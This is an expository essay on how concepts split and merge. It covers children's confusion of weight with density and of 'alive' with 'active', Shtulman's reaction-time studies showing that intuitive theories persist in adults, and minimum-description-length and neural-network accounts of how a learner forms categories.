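Bodies can still be ranked by hotness even when the hotter one has the lower temperature number. In a magnetic field, the nuclei of some crystals can hold only a limited amount of energy. Near that limit, adding energy leaves fewer possible arrangements, so entropy falls and Boltzmann's definition gives a negative absolute temperature. Yet these nuclei give up energy to any ordinary body they touch, which makes them hotter than anything with a positive temperature. Some physicists doubt that these states have a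 true temperature. In systems far from equilibrium, such as a fluid under strong shear, the definitions based on molecular motion and on entropy can also give slightly different values.

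## How do children's concepts change?

Black had to separate heat, which adds up, from temperature, which does not. Children face a similar problem with weight and density. Two identical steel blocks weigh twice as much as one, but the steel in them is no denser. Susan Carey and Marianne Wiser, who had studied the Florentine Experimenters, worked with Carol Smith to find out whether children start with a single concept that covers both weight and density.

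The psychologists Jean Piaget and Bärbel Inhelder claimed that young children confuse weight with size. Some of the children they interviewed thought popcorn became heavier when it popped, because it got bigger. But a child with two distinct concepts could say this too, if she believed bigger things always weigh more. So in *On differentiation*, Smith, Carey and Wiser (1985) designed simpler tasks, which a child could get right without knowing how size and weight are related.

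### Sorting steel from aluminium

In one study, 78 children aged three to nine in and around Cambridge, Massachusetts, predicted which cubes would fit into a box and which would make a foam rubber bridge collapse. Some cubes were large and light and others were small and heavy, so a child who confused size with weight should have made mistakes on those. The children made only 11 errors in 624 predictions about the box. They made more errors about the bridge, but they were no more likely to be wrong about the misleading cubes than about the others. Even the three-year-olds therefore seemed to have separate concepts of size and weight.

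Density was much harder. The researchers used pairs of equal size to teach the children that steel is heavier than aluminium. Then they covered ten new blocks in yellow paper and asked the children to sort them into a steel family and an aluminium family. The blocks weighed:

| Material | Weights in grams |
|---|---|
| Aluminium | 21, 54, 164, 263, 300 |
| Steel | 72, 148, 441, 715, 850 |

A child who sorts by weight alone, calling everything over 200 grams steel, will misclassify the two lightest steel blocks and the two heaviest aluminium blocks. Those four blocks accounted for 85 percent of the errors. In a third task, children held two uncovered cylinders and said whether one was "made of a heavier kind of stuff". Again, nearly all their mistakes came from judging by weight.

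A child with no concept of density would also make these mistakes, so the errors alone do not show that the children had a single concept for weight and density. Better evidence is that many children allowed for size on some blocks and not on others. They were more likely to get a difficult block right if they had recently handled a block of similar size in the other metal. On average, the last such block had come 1.8 blocks earlier when they were right and 3.1 blocks earlier when they were wrong. How recently they had handled one made no difference for children who sorted purely by weight. A few children also made the opposite mistake, choosing the denser of two cylinders as the heavier one although it weighed less.

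Smith and colleagues conclude that these children had a single concept of heaviness with two components, "heavy" and "heavy for its size". It is natural for one concept to contain both, because "heavy" always implies a comparison. A heavy telephone is not a heavy piece of furniture. As with the Experimenters' "heat", the question is whether the components are used for different purposes. An adult uses weight to predict whether a bridge will hold and density to work out what a block is made of, and can explain how the two are related. The children used whichever component the task made more noticeable, and they had no separate generalisations about each.

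Taking the density tasks together, the researchers classified the children like this:

| Age | Went by weight, or had no clear pattern | Mixed the two | Kept them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 4 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 | 0 |
| 6–7 | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| 8–9 | 0 | 4 | 8 |

The researchers describe three stages, in which children first have a concept of weight but none of density, then a single concept that mixes the two, and finally a separate concept of each. The trend supports these stages, but they overlap a good deal. Half the three-year-olds already mixed weight and density, and a third of the oldest children still did.

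Difficulty adjusting for size certainly contributed to the younger children's mistakes, but they also seem not to have understood density. When children held a block in each hand and had to say which was steel, they went by weight almost twice as often as when they sorted the same blocks one at a time. But children under eight did no better with the cylinders, which should have been easier because the children could see the materials and had already felt that brass was heavier than a piece of aluminium the same size.

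Interviews about matter suggest why density is hard to grasp. Three-quarters of the four- to six-year-olds said that a piece of Styrofoam weighed nothing. Many thought that a ball of clay was heavier than a playdough ball of the same size, but that tiny pieces of each weighed the same, because neither weighed anything. If weight is how heavy a thing feels, a crumb has none, so it makes little sense to call clay a heavy material whatever the amount. Most of the eight- and nine-year-olds said that everything has to weigh something. Only 24 children took part in the interview about weight, so the percentages are rough. On this account, children cannot fully separate density from weight until they also change their idea of what a material is.

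### Short worms and living things

Carey's other main example is biology, where children also merge two categories. The psychologist Barbara Dosher asked her four-year-old son whether pigeons have baby pigeons. He said yes, and that dogs have baby dogs and cats have baby cats. When she asked about worms, he thought for a long time and answered that worms have short worms. He explained that babies are small and helpless and need bigger creatures to look after them. He said she could call short worms babies if she liked, but then she might as well call small rocks baby rocks.

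Carey argues that preschool children think of animals mainly as things that act. To them, legs are for walking, mouths are for eating and making noise, and eating is an activity like playing or having a bath. Plants do nothing that a child can see, so children class them with rocks as natural things that do not act. They find it nonsensical to say that a plant eats or has babies, as an adult would if asked what a table had for lunch.

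Older children learn that food and air keep the body working, that bodies grow and reproduce, and that death happens when the body stops working. Plants also grow, reproduce and die, so children can group them with animals in a new category of living things. This is coalescence, and not just a new grouping like "furniture", because younger children saw animals and plants as fundamentally different. Carey first thought that children completed the change by about age ten, but she later revised this to seven or eight.

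Children's understanding of the word "alive" changes at the same time. At three, Carey's daughter Eliza thought it was funny that statues are not alive but you can still see them, since her grandfather was dead and she could not see him. She seems to have had a single idea of "not alive" where adults distinguish being dead from never having lived. Piaget had found that children under six or seven often say that the sun, the wind and cars are alive, and researchers have since replicated this result hundreds of times. When Carey asked preschoolers for examples of things that are not alive, they named George Washington, monsters and pictures, but not tables or chairs. So a child who says that the sun is alive may mean that it is real, present and active, which is true.

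Other psychologists, including Frank Keil and Susan Gelman, think preschoolers already have a simple theory of biology, in which each species has a hidden essence or body parts have purposes. If so, children's concepts change less than Carey claims, although a child with such a theory could still lack a category that includes both plants and animals.

### Learning facts and changing concepts

Children might only be learning more facts, not changing their concepts. To tell the difference, Carey (2011) says in *Precis of the origin of concepts*, psychologists first have to specify what determines a concept's meaning. She holds that meaning depends both on the things in the world a concept is connected to and on the part it plays in a person's reasoning.

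One sign she looks for is a change in which properties are thought to explain the others, as with Linnaeus's whales. A young child thinks that being small and helpless makes something a baby. An older child thinks a baby is an animal's offspring, and that this explains why it is small and often helpless. Another sign is that children move something into a new basic category, as when they come to think of the earth as a planet.

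Carey also has evidence that some learning depends on different abilities from those used to gather facts. In *Becoming a Cognitive Scientist* (2022), she describes a study she did with Susan Johnson of ten adults with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition that lowers IQ but leaves language relatively intact. The adults' vocabulary and knowledge of animal facts were like those of 13-year-olds, but they answered like four-year-olds on tasks about life, death and the body. One woman had read several vampire novels, but her only explanation for why vampires bite people was that they "must have an inordinate fondness for necks".

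In a later study, Carey and her colleagues taught children about the body and also told them isolated facts, for example that crickets have ears on their legs. Vocabulary scores predicted how many of the facts the children learned, while progress in understanding the body depended on how well they could switch between rules and suppress a first response. These results make it hard to treat conceptual change as just learning more facts. But they don't settle whether the children acquired new concepts, because a complicated set of beliefs might be hard to learn even if every concept in it were familiar.

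### Can adults translate what children say?

The idea that two theories can be incommensurable comes from Kuhn and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend. Feyerabend held that a deep enough change of theory alters the meaning of every term in the theory. For example, he thought nobody could define Newton's concept of mass within general relativity, because the definition would have to assume that signals can travel at any speed. Kuhn came to a more moderate view, that the change affects only a cluster of terms that people learn together. Carey adopts Kuhn's version and calls it local incommensurability.

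Another philosopher, Philip Kitcher, explains how this can happen. Speakers usually have several ways to fix what a word refers to, such as a definition, a sample or a recipe, and they assume that all of them pick out the same thing, but a later theory may imply that they do not. If "phlogiston" means whatever burning things give off, a modern chemist will say that it refers to nothing. But the chemist can tell from Joseph Priestley's description of how to make "dephlogisticated air" that he had made oxygen, or air rich in oxygen.

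Replacing Priestley's phrase with "oxygen" in some sentences and "air rich in oxygen" in others would fail for the same reason as using two words for the Experimenters' "heat". The translation would lose his idea that everything without phlogiston had something important in common. Kuhn concludes that historians learn the language of such a text and teach it to their readers, rather than translating it.

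Carey thinks adults have to do the same with children. If we replace a child's "not alive" with "dead" when she speaks of her grandfather and "inanimate" when she speaks of a statue, her remark about statues no longer makes sense. She can still usually talk to adults without trouble, because they share the rest of their vocabulary. Dosher learned that her son meant something different by "baby" only because she happened to ask about worms. Carey admits she knows of no word in children's speech like "phlogiston", which has no counterpart in the later theory. But she points out that Newton's physics has no such word either, and philosophers still count it as incommensurable with Einstein's.

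Khalidi (1998), in *Incommensurability in cognitive guise*, argues that her evidence does not require any of this. He thinks an adult can interpret a child's words in three ways:

1. The child has the adult concept and some false beliefs. Dosher's son has our concept of a baby but wrongly believes that worms do not have babies.
2. The child has an adult concept but uses another word for it. By "alive" the child means "active".
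3. The child has a concept that adults lack, so we have to coin a word for it. This may be true of "dead".

Having to coin one new word does not make a theory untranslatable, and Khalidi sees no need to coin others for "baby", "animal" or "alive". He accepts that he would have to reconsider if translation required a whole cluster of new words.

He gives two general reasons for preferring shared concepts. First, if adults and children mean different things by "baby", they don't really disagree about whether worms have babies, though they appear to. Nobody has a logic of partial contradiction for concepts that partly overlap. Second, if nearly all of a child's concepts change at once, it is hard to see how she gets from one set to the next.

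Carey's best reply concerns "alive". For young children, "dead" means "not alive", so if one word needs a new translation, the other probably does too. "Active" is a poor translation of the child's "alive". Children don't offer tables, which are inactive, as examples of things that are not alive, but they do offer monsters, which are very active but not real. So at least two words are hard to translate, and they are connected in the way Kuhn's account requires. The child's "heavy", which Khalidi does not discuss, is a further case from another domain.

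Khalidi's case is stronger for "baby". Adults also think of babies as small and helpless, and the boy's answer about worms is what we would expect from someone who shares our concept and knows little about worms. His remark about rocks suggests that he did not think of babies mainly as offspring, but it is only one remark. The evidence therefore suggests that adults have to learn a few small clusters of concepts from children, but not that there is a general barrier between adults and children.

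### Placeholders

Khalidi's second reason is a version of a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor put to Carey for years. Fodor argued that learning means forming and testing a hypothesis, and that we can only state a hypothesis in concepts we already have. If so, nobody can learn a really new concept, and Fodor accepted that even the concept of a carburetor must be innate.

Carey's answer is a process she calls bootstrapping. A learner first memorises a set of symbols and how they relate to one another, without knowing what they stand for. The symbols are placeholders, and the learner gives them meaning later by connecting them to things she already understands. Her main example is counting, which children learn in several steps:

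1. A two-year-old learns to recite "one, two, three" up to ten. She knows the order of the words but not which numbers they refer to. If someone asks her for three toy fish, she hands over a handful.
2. She learns that "one" means one thing. It takes her six months or more to learn "two", and longer to learn "three" and "four". She can do this because even infants can keep track of three or so objects at once.
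3. She notices that when she counts a small group, the last word she says is also the word for how many there are.
4. She connects two kinds of "next", the next word in the list and a group with one more thing in it. She then concludes that this holds for the whole list, so that "eight" must mean one more than "seven".

Before the last step, the child had no way to represent exactly seven things. Infants also have a sense of approximate number, but it is too imprecise to tell seven from eight reliably. On Carey's account, the child formed the new concepts by combining a meaningless list with an understanding of small groups, so she did not need to have them already.

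Smith and Wiser used the same idea to teach density. Their students worked with pictures of dots in boxes. Three boxes with four dots each contain twelve dots, and doubling the boxes doubles the total but leaves four dots in each box. Once students understand how the three numbers are related, they can let boxes stand for volume, dots for weight and dots per box for density. Teachers also asked them to imagine dividing a grain of rice again and again. Most students agreed that a small enough piece would weigh nothing, and then had to explain how a pile weighing two grams could consist of such pieces. Carey reports that this teaching worked better than a closely matched course without the models.

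The success of the course shows that such models help, but it is weaker evidence that children use the same process on their own. Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Beyond the building blocks model*, agree with Carey that people can learn new basic concepts, but argue that bootstrapping is several processes and that people can also learn such concepts in other ways. In *Concept Innateness, Concept Continuity, and Bootstrapping* (2011), Carey replied to some critics who doubted that such conceptual changes happen at all and to others who thought them much more common than she did.

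The fourth step also has a difficulty. To conclude that each word means "one more" than the last, a child seems to need a general idea of one more, which is already close to the concept of number. Carey later wrote of a "nagging problem" in her account, because mathematicians build the whole numbers out of logic, which neither of the infant systems supplies. She has since studied how much logic infants have. If they have enough, Fodor was partly right about where number comes from, though this would do little to show that children are born with the concept of density.

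### Theories, categories or pieces

Three other psychologists have well-known accounts of how children think before they learn the scientific view, and researchers can test where the accounts' predictions differ from Carey's.

Stella Vosniadou thinks children have framework theories, built on assumptions such as that the ground is flat and that unsupported things fall. In her view, children interpret what adults tell them to fit these assumptions, so they should make only a few kinds of mistake, and each child should answer consistently. In 1992 she and William Brewer questioned 60 American schoolchildren about the shape of the earth. Some said it was a hollow ball with people living on flat ground inside. Others described two earths, a flat one that we live on and a round one in the sky. Vosniadou and Brewer judged that 49 of the 60 children used a single model consistently.

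Micheline Chi argues that students find heat and electric current hard because they put them in the wrong very broad category, classing them as substances when they are processes. She predicts that errors within a category will be easy to correct and errors across categories will be hard to correct, and that teaching the right category first should help. James Slotta and Chi found some support for this when students who had first studied a certain kind of process in general later understood electric current better than other students did.

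Andrea diSessa thinks beginners have many small pieces of knowledge, such as the idea that more effort produces a bigger result, and doubts that they have a theory. He thinks the details of a question determine which pieces they use. He therefore predicts that a child's answers will vary from one question to the next, and that children will learn mostly by reorganising these pieces rather than replacing them.

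Later studies have weakened Vosniadou's 1992 finding that children hold consistent wrong models of the earth's shape. When Gavin Nobes and his colleagues let children choose between ready-made pictures, the children gave more correct answers and showed little sign of such models. The researchers also gave adults drawing and interview questions like Vosniadou's, and many of them gave odd answers too, so the questions themselves probably confused people. diSessa and two colleagues repeated a Greek study of children's ideas about force, using American students, and found far less consistency than the original study had.

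On Chi's account, children should easily learn to separate weight from density, because both are properties of matter, but it takes them years. Her account works better for plants, which children have to reclassify from inert to living things.

It is harder to choose between Carey's and diSessa's accounts. The children who sorted blocks correctly just after handling a similar one behaved as diSessa would predict, and his account may be the better guide to what a child will say next. But it doesn't explain why children confused weight with density but hardly ever with size, or why some changes go together. In Smith and colleagues' interviews, most of the children who understood that an object consists of its material at every point also gave a general reason why cut-up paper is still paper. Only one of the six who thought "made of" meant "constructed from" did so. Carey's theory predicts such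 links, though the researchers admit that the changes did not all happen at the same time in each child.

### Children have teachers

Unlike scientists, young children don't set out to build theories or design experiments to test them. Smith and colleagues stress that they did not know whether the same mental process separates concepts in children and scientists. Elizabeth Spelke, who later ran a laboratory with Carey, argued that real conceptual change happens only among scientists who are deliberately building theories.

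A child also learns from people who already have the finished theory. Carey argues that children still arrive at concepts adults do not have because they attach each new word to the ideas they have when they hear it. When Eliza learned "alive" and "dead", she had no idea of a body as something that can stop working. But adults kept using the words in their own sense, and each misunderstanding gave her a chance to correct hers. Adults also supply the placeholders. They teach children the list of number words, and someone who already understood density designed the pictures of dots and boxes. By contrast, nobody could give Black a model in which heat and temperature were already separate.

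So we can infer little about where children would end up alone from the fact that nearly all educated children acquire the adult concepts of density and living things. Their mistakes are better evidence, because no adult teaches a child that Styrofoam weighs nothing or that the sun is alive, yet many children reach both conclusions. Researchers have found the same answers about the sun for nearly a century. Children with similar senses and experience seem to form similar categories without being taught, including categories they later have to give up.

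## Does the old concept disappear once a better one is learned?

Experiments over the past two decades suggest that an intuitive theory often survives after a person learns the scientific one, and that educated adults have to overrule it. Psychologists call this explanatory coexistence. They had long assumed that the new concept replaces the old one in cases such as children's understanding of life. Most eight-year-olds know that plants are alive, so they seem to have given up the preschooler's idea that living things are things that move by themselves.

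### Bricks and bubbles

Asking adults what they believe won't reveal an idea they have learned to reject, so Andrew Shtulman, a psychologist at Occidental College, measures how long they take to answer. His participants read short statements and press a key for true or false as quickly as they can. "Bricks have weight" and "bubbles have weight" are both true and almost equally easy to read, but only the second conflicts with the childhood idea that weight is how heavy a thing feels. Someone who no longer has that idea should confirm both equally fast.

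False statements stop participants from simply answering "true" every time. Shtulman and Young (2024), in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, use sets of four:

| Statement | By intuition | By science |
|---|---|---|
| Bricks occupy space | true | true |
| Numbers occupy space | false | false |
| Air occupies space | false | true |
| Rainbows occupy space | true | false |

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel gave 150 college students 200 statements about ten fields of science (*Scientific knowledge suppresses but does not supplant earlier intuitions*, 2012). The students took almost half a second longer, on average, to respond when intuition and science disagreed, according to Scientific American's *Your Scientific Reasoning Is More Flawed Than You Think*. Shtulman and Harrington's *Tensions Between Science and Intuition Across the Lifespan*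 (2016) adds that the conflict appeared for 86 percent of the 50 concepts tested.

An earlier version with 65 students, which Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011), in *Ghosts of Theories Past*, describe, had the same design. Its results by field were:

| Field | Correct when intuition and science agree | Correct when they conflict | Extra time in conflict (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 90% | 74% | 600 |
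| Germs | 90% | 69% | 256 |
| Inheritance | 78% | 70% | 102 |
| Matter | 90% | 61% | 404 |
| Physiology | 94% | 71% | 518 |
| Astronomy | 83% | 66% | 243 |
| Evolution | 72% | 47% | 172 |
| Mechanics | 78% | 50% | 151 |
| Thermodynamics | 85% | 61% | 560 |
| Waves | 81% | 59% | 374 |

Guessing would give 50 percent, so on evolution and mechanics many of these students had probably never learned the science. Their answers are weak evidence of what happens to an old concept after someone learns a better one. Shtulman's later studies of life and matter are more useful, because nearly all students learn those topics at school and answer most of the questions correctly.

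### Age, expertise and teaching

Shtulman and Harrington gave the 200 statements to 104 younger adults, with an average age of 19.6, and 48 older adults, with an average age of 65.1. The two groups were equally accurate, but the delay was 0.36 seconds in the younger group and 0.69 seconds in the older group, whereas it should shrink over a lifetime if old theories faded with disuse. Older people answered everything more slowly, but the delay was also a larger share of their usual response time, about 16 percent compared with 10 percent for younger people. The statements about fractions account for a good part of the difference between the groups. Without them, the delays would be about 0.31 and 0.54 seconds.

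Ten of the older adults were science professors. They made fewer mistakes than the others but still took 0.46 seconds longer on conflicting statements. The delay was 0.82 seconds for humanities professors and 0.72 seconds for people in other occupations. Shtulman and Harrington found no statistically reliable difference between the three delays, but with only ten scientists they could easily have missed one. Most of the statements were also outside any one professor's field.

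Other researchers have tested scientists on questions closer to their own subjects. Robert Goldberg and Sharon Thompson-Schill found in 2009 that biology professors at Yale took longer to classify plants as living than to classify animals as living. Shtulman and Young point out that a biologist who studies reactions inside cells may think about whether plants are alive no more often than anyone else. *An fMRI study of scientists with a Ph.D. in physics*, published in 2021, used 128 statements, half of them about physics. Shtulman and Young cite it as evidence that scientists are faster and more accurate than other people but still hesitate when a statement conflicts with intuition. Expertise therefore seems to weaken the conflict but not remove it.

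The conflict also appears in children. Young and Shtulman (2020), in *How Children's Cognitive Reflection Shapes Their Science Understanding*, tested 142 children aged 5 to 12 before and after a seven-minute tutorial on either life or matter. The children took 260 milliseconds longer over conflicting statements. After the tutorial, their accuracy on conflicting statements about the topic they had studied rose by 9.4 percentage points, but the delay did not shrink. Children who did well on trick questions, such as what cows drink (water, not milk), learned the most.

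Shtulman and Young tried two ways of reducing the conflict in adults. In the first experiment, 100 students saw pictures between the statements. Some saw scientific images, such as diagrams of forces for statements about weight, and others saw everyday ones, such as dumbbells and scales. The scientific pictures made students slightly more accurate but no faster. In the second experiment, 138 students took a seven-minute tutorial. In the topic they studied, the gap in accuracy between conflicting and other statements fell from 10 percentage points to 4. The delay fell from 138 milliseconds to 101 across both topics. It fell as much in the topic they had not studied, so they had probably just got used to the task.

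Shtulman and Young conclude that people who learn science add a second way of representing a topic and learn when to prefer it, rather than refining the one they had. The results fit this conclusion well, but seven minutes is very little teaching, and professional scientists are faster, which suggests that years of practice have a larger effect.

### Could practice or word association explain the delay?

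People may take longer to recall counterintuitive facts because they learned them less thoroughly. Scientific American argues against this explanation by noting that the most accurate students in the 2012 study were especially slow on conflicting statements. But careful students might both make fewer mistakes and spend more time on hard questions, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. Shtulman and Legare (2020), in *Competing Explanations of Competing Explanations*, found some evidence that practice matters, since students who had taken more science and mathematics courses were slightly faster at judging counterintuitive statements.

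If lack of practice were the whole explanation, the delay should be longest in fields that students learn late. Shtulman and Valcarcel report that it was, but their figures for separate fields don't support this. The delay averages 376 milliseconds for the five fields they class as early (the first five in the table) and 300 for the five they class as late. Without fractions, the early average is 320, so the two groups differ little. This also counts against their own account, since they expected recently abandoned theories to interfere more.

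Another possibility is that people rarely come across the words together. Most people accept "cows drink milk" because they associate cows with milk, not because they have a theory of what cows drink. Shtulman and Legare tested this explanation with 134 students, who each judged 400 statements about life and matter. The researchers measured association by counting how often each statement's subject and predicate appeared in the same documents in a large research database. They also asked students to rate how well each thing fitted an intuitive theory. For life, this meant whether it moves on its own, has goals and senses its surroundings. For matter, it meant whether people can see, feel and lift it.

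The ratings explained 35 percent of the variation in accuracy between statements, while word association explained 10 percent. For speed, the figures were 26 and 5 percent. The two measures make different predictions about petunias and owls. The word "alive" appeared in 0.76 percent of the documents that mentioned petunias and 0.81 percent of those that mentioned owls, so word association predicts almost no difference between them. Students rated owls at 4.9 out of 5 for animal-like properties and petunias at 3.5. They took 0.86 seconds to confirm that owls are alive and never got it wrong, whereas for petunias they took 1.06 seconds and were wrong 11 percent of the time.

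The comparison somewhat favours the ratings, because they came from the same group of students as the answers, while the documents came from many authors writing at different times. Shtulman and Legare acknowledge this and suggest trying other measures of association. Still, a three- to fivefold difference is large, so association is unlikely to be the main cause.

The ratings are weaker evidence that students have a second theory. A person could have a single concept of living things and still be slow to recognise its less typical members, just as someone with one theory of birds might hesitate over whether a penguin is a bird. This would explain the results for petunias, but it is harder to apply to a statement such as "the Earth revolves around the Sun". It also doesn't explain why people with Alzheimer's disease, even with plenty of time, tend to define life by movement, leave plants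 out of their examples and say that the sun and the wind are alive. They may work this out afresh from what they see, but their answers closely resemble children's.

Another objection is that the task itself causes the conflict. "Weight" can mean how heavy something feels or the pull of gravity on its mass, and participants may hesitate over which the experimenter intends. Shtulman and Legare reply that people still hesitate after a tutorial has taught them the scientific meaning. This is a reasonable answer, though a short lesson may not remove all doubt about what a question means. Even if the objection is right, the old concept has not disappeared, because someone who has to choose between two meanings must have kept both.

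diSessa's view of beginners' knowledge as many small pieces suggests that adults might keep isolated beliefs and not whole theories. Shtulman and Harrington object that the delay appeared for at least four of the five concepts in every field. A large number of separate beliefs could produce the same pattern, however, so the delays show that something from childhood survives but not how well organised it is.

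### Do people think of the intuitive answer first?

*Priming Counterintuitive Scientific Ideas* argues that students fall back on intuition under pressure because they reach it first. Brain scans fit the idea that people first think like a child and then correct the mistake, since areas linked to detecting errors and holding back responses are more active when people answer counterintuitive questions correctly. But the scans would also fit both answers coming to mind at once, because a person would still need to hold back the wrong one.

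Response times cannot show which answer came to mind first either, because they record only when a person has finished deciding. Feeney and Travers, in *Are naïve and scientific theories accessed by reasoning processes sequentially*, tracked mouse movements instead. In experiments of this kind, participants move the cursor from the bottom of the screen to one of two answers at the top. If the intuitive answer came to mind first, the cursor should start towards it and then turn towards the scientific one. Feeney and Travers asked 200 questions in ten fields and, like Shtulman, found that people were slower when intuition and science disagreed. But intuitive theories did not influence the cursor any earlier than scientific ones did.

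This result independently supports the delay and suggests that people consider both answers at once. The study's one-page summary gives no figures, so we can't tell how small a head start the method could have detected. Shtulman and Young now describe the two ideas as arising in parallel, which fits the result. On this view, an adult who has learned the science doesn't have to start from the childhood theory each time.

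### Useful concepts and unwanted ones

People often have good reasons to keep an old concept after learning a better one. Shtulman and Harrington suggest that "sun accretion" would be more accurate than "sunrise", and "insulating coat" more accurate than "warm coat", but few people would benefit from adopting these terms. An astronomer who says "sunrise" can predict when it will get light without believing that the Sun goes round the Earth, and a cook can ask for fish at the market without denying that the ancestors of cows were fish.

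Young and Shtulman describe an experiment in which Vosniadou and colleagues asked schoolchildren whether water belongs with cola, lemonade and milk or with ice, vapour and snow. The children preferred to group it with the drinks and took longer when they chose the other forms of H2O. Both groupings are correct, and the intuitive one is more useful for choosing something to drink.

A person who fails to suppress an old concept may give the intuitive answer when they want to give the scientific one, or take longer to give the scientific one. Under time pressure, for example, some professional physicists accept that moss forms around rocks to stop soil erosion. Whether a concept is useful depends partly on whether people can set it aside. Shtulman and Young's students mostly could, though it took them about a tenth of a second longer. That delay would rarely matter in ordinary life, but mistakes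 made in a hurry might.

An old concept can be both useful and hard to suppress, but these two explanations for why it persists have different implications for a learner that never had a childhood theory. If people keep old concepts only because they cannot erase what they learned first, a machine that began with the scientific category would have nothing to suppress. It would avoid our delays and mistakes, but nobody could count on it to have the folk category by default, as people do.

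If folk concepts last instead because they are useful, a learner could acquire them at any stage, provided it had similar uses for them. A machine that helped cooks would have a reason to learn what they mean by "fish", even if it had learned about clades first, while one that dealt only with evolutionary trees would have much less reason to.

These explanations are hard to tell apart by studying people, because nearly everyone formed the intuitive theory first and still finds it useful. Shtulman and Legare note that "sunrise" has survived while "phlogiston" has not, and suggest that this is because only "sunrise" matches an intuitive theory that people still hold. But people today also never learned about phlogiston as small children, so its disappearance fits either explanation. A system trained on human writing would be a different case, since its training text could include both "sunrise"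 and the rotation of the Earth, with neither coming first.

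## What makes a learner split or merge a category?

A machine with no childhood theory to suppress would still need a way to decide which things to group together. One answer is that a category is worth having if it shortens the total description of everything the learner has observed. This is the minimum description length principle, and Jorma Rissanen published a version of it in 1978. The description consists of a model of the categories and their usual traits, plus a record of whatever the model fails to predict. A new category lengthens the model, so it is worth adding only if it shortens the record by more.

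Hu writes the quantity to minimise as

K(P) − log₂ P(x)

Here x is the data, P is a model that gives a probability to any possible data, and K(P) is the number of bits needed to state the model. An event to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to record, so less probable events take more bits. An event with a probability of one half takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of one in ten takes about 3.3.

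### A hundred water animals

Suppose a learner has recorded 100 water animals, ten of which are whales. It has also recorded *m* yes-or-no traits, such as having lungs, that every whale has and none of the other animals has. If the learner uses one category for all 100, its model can only state that 10 percent of them have each trait. The cost of each trait is then:

1. The ten animals with the trait cost 3.32 bits each, or 33.2 in all.
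2. The 90 animals without it cost 0.152 bits each, or 13.7 in all.
3. The model has to state the figure of 10 percent. A common convention sets the cost of such a parameter at ½ log₂ 100, or 3.3 bits. A frequency estimated from 100 cases is uncertain by up to about a tenth, so it is enough to pick one of ten levels.

That makes 50.2 bits per trait, or 50.2*m* in total.

With two categories, the learner must first record which animals are whales. This also takes 50.2 bits, because being a whale is a yes-or-no trait that ten of the animals have. The other traits then need no further bits for each animal, since the category predicts them perfectly. But the model needs two frequencies for every trait, one for whales and one for the rest, which together take 6.6 bits per trait. The total is 50.2 + 6.6*m* bits.

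| Traits that separate whales | One category (bits) | Two categories (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2 | 56.9 |
| 2 | 100.4 | 63.5 |
| 10 | 502.2 | 116.7 |

The split takes at least two traits to justify, because with only one the category would just rename the trait. Each trait after the second saves another 43.6 bits.

Traits that whales share with the other animals count slightly against the split, because splitting means recording their frequencies twice. With *m* separating traits and *s* shared ones, splitting is worthwhile when 43.6*m* is greater than 50.2 + 3.3*s*. If there are ten separating traits, a single category is better only when there are more than 116 shared ones. A learner can use the same inequality to decide whether to merge two categories it already has.

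This explains why people have a category of whales, but the dispute in New York in 1818 was about which larger group whales belonged to. A learner can treat whales as a subgroup of a larger category and record only the exceptions. If it knows two traits on which whales differ from fish and four on which they differ from land mammals, such as legs and hair, classing whales as fish gives a shorter description because it needs two exceptions instead of four. If dissection reveals eight more traits that whales share with land mammals but not with fish, classing them as fish needs ten exceptions and classing them as mammals still needs four, so whales belong with the mammals.

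The counts are invented, but the arm bones and the ear passage that Mitchill described were additional traits of this kind. Someone who knew whales only from the outside could reasonably have kept classifying them as fish.

The example also makes the learner's task look too easy, because we told the learner which ten animals to separate. There are about 6 × 10²⁹ ways to divide 100 animals into two groups, so no learner could compare them all.

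### Hu's competing concepts

Hu avoids this search by changing categories a little at a time. He treats all of an agent's experience as one long string of bits, which the agent divides into parts that serve as its concepts. The agent must be able to recover any part from the whole and the remaining parts. He measures the quality of a division by its excess information, which for two parts is

K(part 1) + K(part 2) − K(whole)

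where K is the length of the shortest program that outputs a string. The excess is large when the two parts repeat each other, so a good boundary separates things that have little in common.

Hu describes existing concepts as competing to explain new data. In the simplest case, the learner calculates how many bits it would need to describe a new item using each concept, then assigns the item to the concept that needs the fewest. Suppose a newly caught animal has ten recorded traits. If the learner's concept of fish gives each trait a probability of 10 percent, the description takes 33 bits. If its concept of mammal gives each trait a probability of 90 percent, the description takes 1.5 bits, so the learner classifies the animal as a mammal. Many such assignments can move the boundary between concepts or lead the learner to split or merge them.

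Hu proves that when both assignments are possible, the learner can choose between them using a few such conditional lengths, without measuring each whole concept again. The result holds up to a small error, and the full rule has extra terms that are omitted in the simplest case. He also proves that information cannot always move between concepts in this way. Another theorem shows that if a short hint is enough for someone to reconstruct a division, the division's excess information must be small, which is why a few examples can convey what an avocado is.

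Nobody can compute K in general. A learner can find a shorter program than its current one, but it usually cannot prove that no shorter program exists. So it can know that a new boundary is better than the old one by its present methods, without knowing whether a better one exists. Hu points out that further computation may reassign an item even without new data.

He supports his scheme mainly with proofs. He shows that k-means, a standard method that assigns each data point to the group with the nearest average, is a simple case of it. For text, he suggests using a language model's probabilities as description lengths. The learner puts sample texts from each group in the prompt and assigns a new text to the group whose samples make it most probable. He reports no experiments with these procedures, so we don't know whether they would recover categories such as "whale" from raw experience.

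Hu's measure also has a trivial solution, in which one concept contains everything, the other is empty, and there is no excess information. Hu replies that real learners cannot compress everything well at once, so a specialised concept will describe some of the data better and absorb that data. This reply is sensible, but it makes a learner's categories depend partly on its limits, since an ideal compressor would not need to divide up the world.

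### Why networks learn broad distinctions first

Neural networks learn by adjusting numerical weights to reduce their errors, not by calculating description lengths. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) worked out exactly how this produces categories in deep linear networks, which have more than one layer of weights but only multiply and add. The network receives an item, such as a canary, and has to predict its properties.

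Their small example has four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Suppose that all four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own, such as flying. We can write this as a matrix of ones and zeros, with a row for each item and a column for each property. A standard technique called singular value decomposition breaks the matrix into separate patterns. Each has a singular value, *s*, which measures how much of the matrix the pattern accounts for:

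| Pattern | Singular value |
|---|---|
| What all four items share | √7, or 2.65 |
| Animals against plants | √3, or 1.73 |
| Canary against salmon | 1 |
| Oak against rose | 1 |

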